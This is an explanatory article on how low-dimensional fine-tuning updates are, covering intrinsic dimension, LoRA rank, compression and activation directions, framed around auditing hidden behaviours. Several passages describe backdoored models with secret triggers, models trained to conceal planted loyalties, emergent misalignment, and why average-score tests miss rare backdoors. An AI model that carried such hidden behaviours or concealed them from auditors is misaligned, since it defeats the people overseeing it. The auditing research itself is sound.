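# How Low-Dimensional Are the Behavioral Changes That Fine-Tuning Introduces?

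## What fine-tuning changes and what "low-dimensional" can mean

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to add a specialty such as mathematics, or to make the model decline harmful requests. It can also introduce behavior that nobody intended, or that somebody added without disclosing it. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, so the change involves as many numbers as the model has weights. GPT-3, the example used in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), has 175 billion.

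Much of the effect seems to need far less than that. Researchers have reproduced most of the gain from fine-tuning on some tasks by training a few hundred numbers or fewer. They have also found single directions inside a model whose strength raises or lowers a whole class of behavior. Such findings are usually called "low-dimensional", but the term covers several distinct measurements, and a low value on one often doesn't tell us whether the others are low.

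### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mostly by multiplying them by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training. The weights stay the same for every input, but the vectors computed as the model runs, called activations, change with the input.

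In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers pass information to each other through a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's own vector. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, does a computation, and adds the result back through another matrix. Later layers can read what a layer adds unless one of them deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation direction is a vector in this space whose strength correlates with a concept or behavior. Researchers can measure that strength on a given input, or add some of the direction to the stream and see how the output changes.

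### Three kinds of further training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the answers a developer wants. It adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this training as the reference point.

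In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that checks the result of a math problem. Developers often run the three methods in sequence. For example, the open model OLMo 2 1B went through SFT, then DPO, then RL, and *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured it stage by stage.

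SFT and RL supply very different amounts of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that SFT supplies a number of bits that grows with the length of the answer, while RL supplies a roughly constant number per attempt. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of *k* useful bits for *k* attempts at a problem in the simplest case, where the grader marks each attempt right or wrong. This is a reason to expect RL to succeed with smaller changes, but it doesn't determine what shape those changes take.

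### Updates, rank and LoRA

The update to a weight matrix W, written ΔW, is the matrix's value after fine-tuning minus its value before. If a layer multiplies an activation *a* by W, fine-tuning shifts the layer's output on that activation by ΔW·*a*. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from this identity.

Singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

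ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. Applying a piece multiplies the activation's component along v by σ and adds that much of u to the output. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Both sets are called singular directions of the update, and they are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank is the number of pieces with nonzero strength, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has rank at most 4,096.

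Real updates from full fine-tuning have full rank, as Altaf points out, but a few of their directions are much stronger than the rest. The strict count is less useful because it ignores this difference, so researchers use measures that take the strength of each direction into account. One is stable rank, the matrix's total squared size divided by the squared size of its strongest singular direction, which can differ greatly from the strict count.

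Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, imposes a low rank from the start. It freezes the original matrix W and trains only an added product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed *r*. In the original method of Hu and colleagues, A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. In practice, a constant also scales BA. Training B and A instead of W reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 131,000 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). After training, one can add BA to W and discard B and A. "Low-rank" describes the change rather than the model, since the merged matrix may still have full rank, as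 *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) notes.

### What auditors look for

A backdoor is a trained-in behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a model that normally names capital cities correctly but agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested when the prompt begins with a certain short phrase.

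Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned only on insecure code and then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication.

Finding hidden behaviors by talking to a model is slow and unreliable. The trigger in Khilar's example is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six quintillion four-token phrases. Behaviors without a secret phrase can escape notice too. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behavior in 35.5% of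 runs, even with ten guesses per run. The most helpful added tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a method whose main advantage is avoiding this "costly search over prompts".

Auditors could also examine the training data, but they often do not have it. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the download site Hugging Face in July 2025, and point out that developers who publish weights often keep their data private. Auditors then have only the fine-tuned model and, usually, the original model it was made from.

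For these reasons, an auditor would like behaviors to be localizable, meaning that a small, identifiable part of the model or update carries the behavior and little else. The auditor could then inspect that part without guessing the trigger, and could monitor it while the model runs. The auditor might also be able to remove the behavior without damaging the rest of the model.

### Five questions under one word

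Whether fine-tuning leaves anything so compact depends on which question one asks.

1. How few numbers must one train to obtain the behavior?
2. What rank does the resulting update have?
3. How many bits must one keep to preserve the behavior?
4. How many activation directions express it?
5. Do different fine-tunes use the same directions?

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measures how few trainable values fine-tuning needs. It writes the fine-tuned weights as θ₀ + P(z), where θ₀ is the original weights, z is a short list of trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads z over the whole model. The intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest z with which training still reaches a chosen share of full performance, in this case 90%. For one model on one paraphrase-detection task, it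 was about 200. This result shows that an adequate solution exists within a small random slice of weight space, but ordinary, unrestricted training may end up outside that slice.

Similarly, when LoRA succeeds at rank 8, some rank-8 update is good enough, but full fine-tuning could still produce a quite different update. Hu and colleagues cited the low intrinsic dimension and only hypothesized that weight changes also have a low "intrinsic rank". Later writers can be less careful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, cites intrinsic dimension to explain why low rank works and adds that LoRA "exploits this directly".

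Counting bits is different again, since one can store a trained number coarsely or finely, and some numbers may not matter at all. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, train a LoRA adapter (the pair B and A), compress it to various file sizes, load it back and measure how much of the improvement survives. If L₀ is the original model's loss on unseen examples, L_raw the loss with the uncompressed adapter, and L_r the loss after compression to size *r*, the retained share is

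(L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw)

The behavioral rate is the smallest compressed adapter size that keeps a chosen share of the fine-tuning gain, usually 90%. It depends on the compression method, so the true minimum could be lower. It also depends on the base model. The same datasets needed different rates on different base models, and even their ranking by rate changed. The error in the compressed weights does not predict well how much of the gain is kept. In one test at about one bit per value, the compressed adapter with the smaller weight error (0.54 against 0.56) kept only 3% of the gain, while the other kept 86%.

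Activation directions describe how a behavior appears inside the model when it runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o. Adding it to the activations made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned versions. The researchers found the direction with a tool trained on the model's general pretraining text, which suggests that something like it existed before the harmful fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning only had to strengthen it, and finding a single direction is little evidence of the rank or size of the weight update.

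The evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuned models share directions. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that many fine-tuned models and adapters of one architecture share a low-rank subspace in each layer. For emergent misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately trained models converged on nearly the same activation direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, instead found no general misalignment direction that transfers between models. Where models do share directions, the cause may be their common starting point. Khilar took two unrelated fine-tunes of one model, both harmless and without backdoors, and ranked every token by how strongly each update acts on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78. An auditor who looked only for the strongest directions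 would mostly find what every fine-tune of that model has.

### Two updates that pull the answers apart

A rank-1 LoRA update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is the product of B, a single column of 4,096 numbers, and A, a single row of 4,096, so training sets 8,192 numbers. Each entry of the update is one number from B times one from A, so if none of these numbers is zero, all 16.8 million entries of the matrix change. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a table with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). All four entries are nonzero, but the second row is twice the first. A low-rank update can therefore change every weight in a matrix, and a list of which weights changed would not show that the update was simple.

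The 8,192 numbers in B and A allow only 8,191 independent choices, because doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) gives the general formula as *r*(*m* + *n* − *r*) for an *m* by *n* matrix of rank *r*. Even at rank 1, the total across a whole model can be large. Thinking Machines calculates that rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million trainable numbers.

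If R is a fixed matrix of the same size, filled with random values, and training adjusts only a scale factor *s*, the update is *s*R and the search has one dimension. The update still has rank 4,096 whenever *s* is not zero, because a random matrix of this kind has full rank with near certainty. Its stable rank is also high. For a square random matrix, stable rank is about a quarter of the maximum, by the formula that Altaf uses as a noise baseline, and rescaling does not change it.

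| | Rank-1 LoRA update | One scale factor on a fixed random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers trained | 8,192 | 1 |
| Entries that can change | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Rank | 1 | 4,096 |
| Stable rank | 1 | about 1,024 |
| Storage at 16 bits per number | about 16 kilobytes | 2 bytes, plus the recipe for R |
| Directions in which the layer's output can move | 1 | 4,096 |

A model would probably learn next to nothing from a single random matrix. But Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the same principle with a few hundred numbers, each scaling a fixed random pattern over all the weights. This does not force the change to any one matrix to be low-rank. A method can also be designed so that its updates have both few trained numbers and low rank. Morris and colleagues trained as few as 13 numbers, but they placed their random matrices between low-rank factors taken from the original weights,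 so those updates are also low-rank.

The rank of an update also does not determine how many activation directions it changes. A rank-1 update in an early layer can shift that layer's output along only one line, but later layers are nonlinear and may spread the effect over many directions. A full-rank update might mainly strengthen one direction the model already had, at least on the prompts that matter.

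The five answers are not equally useful to an auditor. A small number of trainable values, or of bits, shows that the behavior has a short description, but not where to look for it in a given model. A few dominant singular directions would give the auditor places to inspect, though ordinary skills may sit in the same directions as the hidden behavior. An auditor could monitor an activation direction at run time, provided they can find it without already having examples of the behavior. A detector built on one model could be expected to work on the next only if separate fine-tunes share a direction that is specific to the harm.

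## How few trainable numbers are enough

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to measure intrinsic dimension for networks trained from scratch, and Aghajanyan and colleagues later applied it to fine-tuning. Both groups set the weights to θ₀ + P(z), where θ₀ is the starting weights and P is a fixed random map, and train only z, a short list of *d* numbers. Training can therefore reach only a *d*-dimensional slice of weight space that passes through θ₀. The experiment measures how large *d* must be for training to find a good model in such a slice.

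### Why a random slice can contain a solution

Li and colleagues illustrate intrinsic dimension with 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Because there are only ten conditions, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. A random 10-dimensional slice almost surely meets this 990-dimensional set of solutions, just as a random line in ordinary space almost surely meets a given plane. A random 9-dimensional slice almost surely misses it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of conditions.

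A low value thus means that solutions are plentiful. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random slice meets the solution set with probability one, and proves that enlarging the set never raises its intrinsic dimension. Under this strict definition, any solution set of limited extent gets the maximum value, because a random slice always has some chance of missing it. Experimenters get around this by accepting near-solutions and less than certain success, but the result then depends on how near and how certain they require a solution to be.

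### The measurement, step by step

For a language model, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune all the weights in the ordinary way and record the score, say 85% accuracy.
2. Set the target at 90% of that score, here 76.5%.
3. Choose *d*, draw a random map P, and set every entry of z to zero, so that training starts from the original model.
4. Train z alone. Each step computes the usual gradient for all the weights and converts it through P into a gradient for the *d* numbers.
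5. Repeat with several learning rates and keep the best result.
6. Repeat with other values of *d* and report the smallest one that reaches the target.

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained each model on each dataset this way 100 times, with *d* between 10 and 10,000. Storing P as a table at *d* = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes for the larger version of RoBERTa, a text model with roughly 355 million weights. They instead used a structured random transform, which can be applied without storing the table.

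The 90% threshold is a practical compromise. When Li and colleagues required full performance, tiny differences in accuracy changed the result a lot, and it could approach the total number of weights if the comparison model was very well tuned. Even at 90%, the measured value is only an upper bound, because training may fail to find a solution that the slice contains.

### From digit recognition to language models

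Li and colleagues found that a network with 199,210 weights could learn to classify handwritten digits with only about 750 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as it has weights. They then compared 20 networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the number of trainable numbers needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the same problem.

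Aghajanyan and colleagues found much lower values for some pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trainable numbers on MRPC, the paraphrase-detection task mentioned earlier, which has about 3,700 sentence pairs. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with about 363,000 pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

Pretraining seems to account for much of this. The researchers trained the smaller RoBERTa from scratch, saved it every 10,000 updates, and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at each stage. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, even though pretraining never used the data for those tasks, and it was higher for harder tasks throughout. Among existing models, larger ones generally needed fewer trainable numbers on MRPC, but they had also been pretrained differently. The researchers did not run a comparison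 that varied only size because it would have been too expensive.

The 207 numbers therefore encode the change that turns RoBERTa into a passable paraphrase detector. They fit in less than a kilobyte but are useless without the original weights and the random seed that generates P.

### Why a small search does not imply a small change

The fact that 207 numbers are enough does not mean that ordinary fine-tuning makes a similarly simple change. In a one-condition version of the toy problem, for example, 1,000 numbers start at zero and must sum to 1, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Ordinary gradient descent raises each number by 0.001. A search along one random direction also succeeds, but it raises some numbers and lowers others, and these changes largely cancel in the sum. Its update is typically almost 50 times as long as the ordinary one and nearly at right angles to it.

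The measurement also doesn't limit what ordinary training does in the other 999 directions, which leave the sum unchanged. In this example, training doesn't push the numbers in those directions. In a real model, different batches of data push the weights in many directions at once, and most of them may have little effect on the final score. A small search can succeed because there are many solutions, which also means ordinary training can end at many different ones.

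The count also means little unless the experimenter fixes the map in advance, because a map chosen after full fine-tuning never needs more than one trainable number. Suppose P is the finished update from a full fine-tuning run and z is a single number that scales it. Setting z to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, however complicated the update is.

Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown that standard training stays in such a low-dimensional space, although they thought experiments seemed to confirm it. Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, came closer to testing this. They fully fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, saved the weights after each pass through the data, and found the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. They then trained the original model again, only along those directions, using 32 per layer for most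 tasks.

Averaged over eight language-understanding tasks, the smaller RoBERTa scored 84.4 this way, against 85.4 for full fine-tuning. Random slices of equal size reached only 71.1, so directions taken from the task's own training run are far more useful than random ones. They also seem fairly specific to the task. A shared 8-dimensional slice, built from one saved model per task, scored 85.8, but leaving out the task under test lowered the score to 75.6.

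This is better evidence about the actual path of fine-tuning, but it is weaker than the title suggests. Thirty-two saved points span at most 32 dimensions, whatever path the weights took between them. The last point is the finished model, so the slice should pass close to a known solution. Zhang and colleagues also trained the word embeddings and the final classification layer without restriction, so the total number of trained values was much larger than 32 per layer. The experiment shows that one can retrace most of a completed fine-tuning run with few numbers, but it doesn't measure the rank of the resulting update.

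### Sharp transitions, and what moves them

In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the number of trainable parameters, *d*, raises the share of successful runs from near zero to near one over a narrow range. They counted a run as successful if its training loss came within a set tolerance of the loss from full training.

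The shape of the region of acceptable models explains the jump. If that region were a small ball around one point, reaching it with a random slice would take nearly as many dimensions as there are weights. A few dimensions are enough only when the region is wide in most directions and narrow in a few. In an artificial problem with 128 constrained directions, the midpoint of the transition stayed near 114 dimensions while the total number of parameters rose from 1,024 to 16,384. The direction from the starting point to the solution also matters, since changing it at the same distance moved the midpoint by a factor of up to 37.

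In real networks, the transition is sharp but its location depends on almost every choice the experimenter makes:

| What changes | Setting | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of random map | Small image classifier, Cheng and colleagues | 3,072 or 6,144 |
| Optimizer | The same classifier with one map | 3,072 with AdamW, 6,144 with SGD |
| Allowed excess loss | Small digit classifier, Cheng and colleagues | 1,536 at 0.02, 597 at 0.20 |
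| Task | Small vision transformer, Cheng and colleagues | about 600 for 10 classes, about 3,060 for 100 |
| A scale factor for each layer | RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, Aghajanyan and colleagues | 322 without, 207 with |

The count also depends on how well the reference network was trained. For ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, the transition first appeared at roughly 6,000 numbers. The researchers then retrained the full network under conditions closer to those of the restricted runs. It reached a lower loss, which made the target stricter, and none of the dimensions they had tried was enough to meet it.

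Reaching a training target also differs from matching the full model on new examples. In a separate comparison with more data and more careful tuning, ResNet-18 matched full training on test images with 1,048,576 trained numbers, or 9.4% of its weights. That is a large reduction, but it still leaves far more than a few thousand numbers to train.

Cheng and colleagues tested one pretrained language model, a version of BERT with 4.4 million weights, on one sentiment task. The midpoint was 1,792 or 2,560 numbers, depending on the map. They warn against extending this result to large language models without further experiments. The familiar figure of 200 is similarly limited because it comes from a classifier with two possible answers, not a model that writes long replies.

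### The same skill can need very different numbers

Random maps over all the weights are hard to optimize in larger models, so Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used LoRA as the map. They taught grade-school math with 14 kinds of written solution. For each kind, they varied the rank and the set of adapted matrices to find the smallest adapter that reached the same training accuracy.

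For Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, the required number ranged from 1.49 million to 5,246 million. Solutions written as programs and then executed needed the fewest, and answers with no reasoning needed the most. The highest figure exceeds the number of weights in the model because a full-rank adapter stores two large matrices for each matrix it changes. These values are clearly not comparable with the 207 for RoBERTa, but the 14 kinds of solution can be ranked against each other. Kinds that needed fewer numbers generally gave better accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.75 in the 1-billion-parameter version.

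Longer training answers did not need more trainable numbers. Ordinary worked solutions averaged 222 tokens and needed 2.05 million, no more than bare answers averaging 9 tokens. Consistency mattered more than length. When the researchers made half of a set of short solutions incorrect, the requirement rose from 3.92 million to 2,730 million. One explanation is that a model can learn a coherent method by adjusting what it already does, but has to memorize contradictory examples one by one.

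The results also complicate the rule that larger models need fewer trainable numbers. For very terse solutions, the 4B model needed 533 million and the 1B model 31 million, although the larger model had to meet a much higher accuracy target. The intrinsic dimension of "doing math" depends on the model, training data, map and target.

### What a small search can guarantee

Training few numbers has a benefit that doesn't depend on what ordinary training does. If a computer stores each of *d* numbers in *b* bits, training can end in at most 2^(*bd*) different models. With so few candidates and enough examples, it is unlikely that any of them scores well by luck alone. Aghajanyan and colleagues used this argument to derive a bound for *m* training examples:

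true error ≤ training error + a term of order √(*d*/*m*)

For 207 trainable numbers and 3,700 examples, the square root is about 0.24, before constants. If *d* were the full 355 million weights, it would be about 310, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound applies only to a model trained through z, so it does not cover an ordinarily fine-tuned model, even if training through z would also have worked.

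Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful guarantees of this kind for a 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter. Then they trained a "student" to imitate it, using the method behind the 13-number result of Morris and colleagues. Each student update was a weighted sum of 16 fixed patterns, and the researchers rounded the weights to five possible values. If the compressed student adapter takes C bits, the guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus roughly

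√(C · ln 2 / 2*m*)

A 6,000-bit adapter trained on the 456,285 math problems would have a penalty of about 7 percentage points. The teachers' adapters were on average 14,796 times less compressible, which would multiply the penalty by about 120 and make the guarantee useless.

Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of their own measured accuracy. The guarantee covers only the students. Training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave a guaranteed accuracy 15% lower on average, so even when a few numbers can hold most of an improvement, a larger search may be better at finding it.

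### What an average score leaves out

"90% of full performance" can be a weaker requirement than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues found that the smaller RoBERTa scored 94.3% on a sentiment task after full fine-tuning, which puts the threshold at 84.9%. When they froze all the main layers, the model scored 85.3%, so by the usual criterion those layers needed no trainable numbers. On MRPC, full fine-tuning reached 89.3%, but always answering "paraphrase" scores 68.4%, so a model can reach the 80.4% threshold with only 57% of full fine-tuning's improvement over that trivial answer. The behavioral rate avoids this problem because it is based only on the gain.

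Neither measure is sensitive to rare behavior if the test is an ordinary average. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test prompts. Lacking the backdoor would change a low-dimensional copy's average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, while the 90% criterion tolerates a loss of 8.5 points when full accuracy is 85%. The small *d* would then describe only the ordinary skill, and the backdoor could need more numbers, fewer numbers, or different directions.

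The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues have the same limitation. They concern average accuracy on prompts like those in training, so they allow harmful replies on a small share of prompts. A harmful remark that accompanies a correct answer would not lower this accuracy at all.

One could measure the intrinsic dimension of the backdoor itself by replacing average accuracy with the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behavior. But this requires knowing the trigger, which is usually what an auditor is trying to find.

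## When a low-rank adapter matches full fine-tuning

A random slice limits how many numbers training can set. LoRA also limits the rank of the update, so its successes are more direct evidence about rank. Hu and colleagues tested their 2021 hypothesis of a low "intrinsic rank" on GPT-3. In one task, WikiSQL, the model turns questions into database queries. Adapters on two kinds of matrix in each layer scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, but the difference is within the noise.

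The choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. Adapting only one of the two kinds gave 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.0% at rank 64. Hu and colleagues also compared a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter trained from the same model. Only the strongest directions overlapped substantially, so the researchers suspected that the others were mostly noise. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning. They also did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, retraining the whole model could do better on a task in a different language from the pretraining text.

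### Where low ranks fall behind

Thinking Machines ran a more systematic test in 2025. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two supervised datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, using both full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 1 to 512. They compared the models by loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct next token.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Comparing the methods at one shared rate would therefore handicap one of them, so the researchers tried several rates for every rank and, at each point in training, kept the lowest loss that any rate had reached.

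The best learning rate hardly changed with rank. An adapter of rank *r* is a sum of *r* rank-1 pieces, and LoRA usually multiplies this sum by a constant divided by *r*, which makes it a constant times the pieces' average. Each piece has the same expected change at the first training step, so the average does too, whatever the rank.

Whether LoRA appears to match full fine-tuning can depend on the learning rates. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts, with 15 runs each. The first test could not establish that they were equivalent within two percentage points. After the researchers used separate data to select a learning rate for each method, LoRA's score rose 1.88 points to 84.45%, compared with 84.07% for full fine-tuning, and the two were equivalent within one point.

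Thinking Machines found that, with well-chosen learning rates, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. The researchers interpret this as the adapters running out of capacity.

The choice of which matrices to adapt also matters. Each transformer layer has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token's vector separately and contain most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices. In the newer experiments, adapting the MLP matrices alone worked about as well as adapting everything, while adapting attention alone was clearly worse. An attention-only adapter of rank 256 performed worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although both had about 250 million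 trainable parameters. One possible reason is that the matrices with the most weights have the most influence on how full fine-tuning proceeds early on, so an adapter that skips them trains differently.

### Learning from raw code and mathematics

Those datasets were the size developers typically use after pretraining. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, also trained Llama-2 7B on much more text, up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They tested coding on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and mathematics on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

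| Training data | Best LoRA result (rank 256) | Best full fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical web pages | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions with answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Math questions with answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

When training on raw text, full fine-tuning needed about 4 billion tokens to match the best adapter's performance after 16 to 20 billion, and full fine-tuning's lead grew with more data. When training on questions with answers, a rank 256 adapter matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Lower ranks sometimes fell short. After four passes through the coding questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%.

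A rough capacity estimate explains part of this pattern. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that memorizing a typical dataset takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all the layers of Llama-2 7B has about 640 million weights, so it might hold about 1.3 billion bits. This is far less than the roughly 20 billion bits needed to memorize the raw code, but far more than the 73 million needed for the coding questions.

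By the same estimate, a rank-64 adapter has a capacity of about 320 million bits, over four times the information in the coding questions. Yet it scored eight points below the rank-256 adapter at the same stage of training. Either the estimate is poor, or an adapter can have enough capacity and still learn badly.

Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning on raw code produced updates of far higher rank than adapters usually have. They point out that low-rank solutions may still exist, even though training doesn't typically find them.

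### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, however, Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, within the noise, and did so over a wider range of learning rates. It trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder collection of problems, and rewarded correct answers. It chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved that model's math, which would make it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added.

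They then trained Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set of problems. Adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically when each used its best learning rate. Scores on a separate mathematics competition were also similar, and models trained with either method began to check their work and backtrack.

The researchers had expected this from an argument about information. In a policy-gradient method, the kind of reinforcement learning they used, each attempt changes the weights by a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on what the model wrote. The number, called the advantage, depends on how the attempt's reward compares with the average for that problem. The reward can affect the update only through this number, so an attempt graded simply right or wrong supplies at most about one bit. For the MATH experiment this gives

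10,000 problems × 32 attempts × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million trainable parameters, nearly ten times as many. The researchers estimate that supervised training provides about a thousand times more information per token when answers are thousands of tokens long.

This comparison counts each trainable weight as storing about one bit. A 16-bit weight could in principle store 16 bits. The figure of 2 bits per weight comes from experiments that used artificial datasets and very long training. The conclusion holds easily if adapter weights also store 2 bits each, because the rank-1 adapter could then store about 6 million bits, but it would fail if training could use only a twentieth of a bit per weight.

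The argument also assumes a single reward at the end of each attempt. A model could learn much more per attempt if reinforcement learning trained it to predict its surroundings. The 320,000 bits figure is a maximum. If every attempt at a problem fails, for example, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Even where these assumptions hold, the argument shows only that an adapter has enough capacity, not that training will find good weights for it. It also gives no reason to prefer a low-rank update, since a few parameters can control a full-rank one too.

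The limit also applies only to what the model learns from rewards. The direction of each training step depends on the particular text the model sampled, and full fine-tuning can leave traces of that text across all the weights. The total update can therefore be far more complicated than the part that improves the score.

### Thirteen trained numbers

If rank 1 leaves room to spare, smaller adapters might also work. An ordinary rank-1 adapter still needs two vectors for every matrix. Morris and colleagues removed this requirement with a method they call TinyLoRA:

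W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest singular directions of the original matrix W. Morris and colleagues used the top two, so each P is a 2 by 2 matrix of fixed random numbers. Training sets only v₁ to vᵤ, which determine how the update mixes those two directions. Many weight matrices can share these values, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter.

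Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits. Training consisted of three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each, or 90,000 graded attempts. Each grade could supply at most one bit, but this improvement needed far less than that per attempt, so nearly all of the 90,000 possible bits were redundant or unused.

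Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training does worse than reinforcement learning because a worked answer mixes useful steps with incidental wording, and the training treats both alike. In reinforcement learning, useful features occur more often in rewarded attempts, so over many attempts they are reinforced more than incidental ones. However, the model also learned from its own answers in reinforcement learning but from answers written elsewhere in supervised training. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers might need fewer trained parameters.

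The researchers also trained the same model on harder problems and tested it on six sets:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

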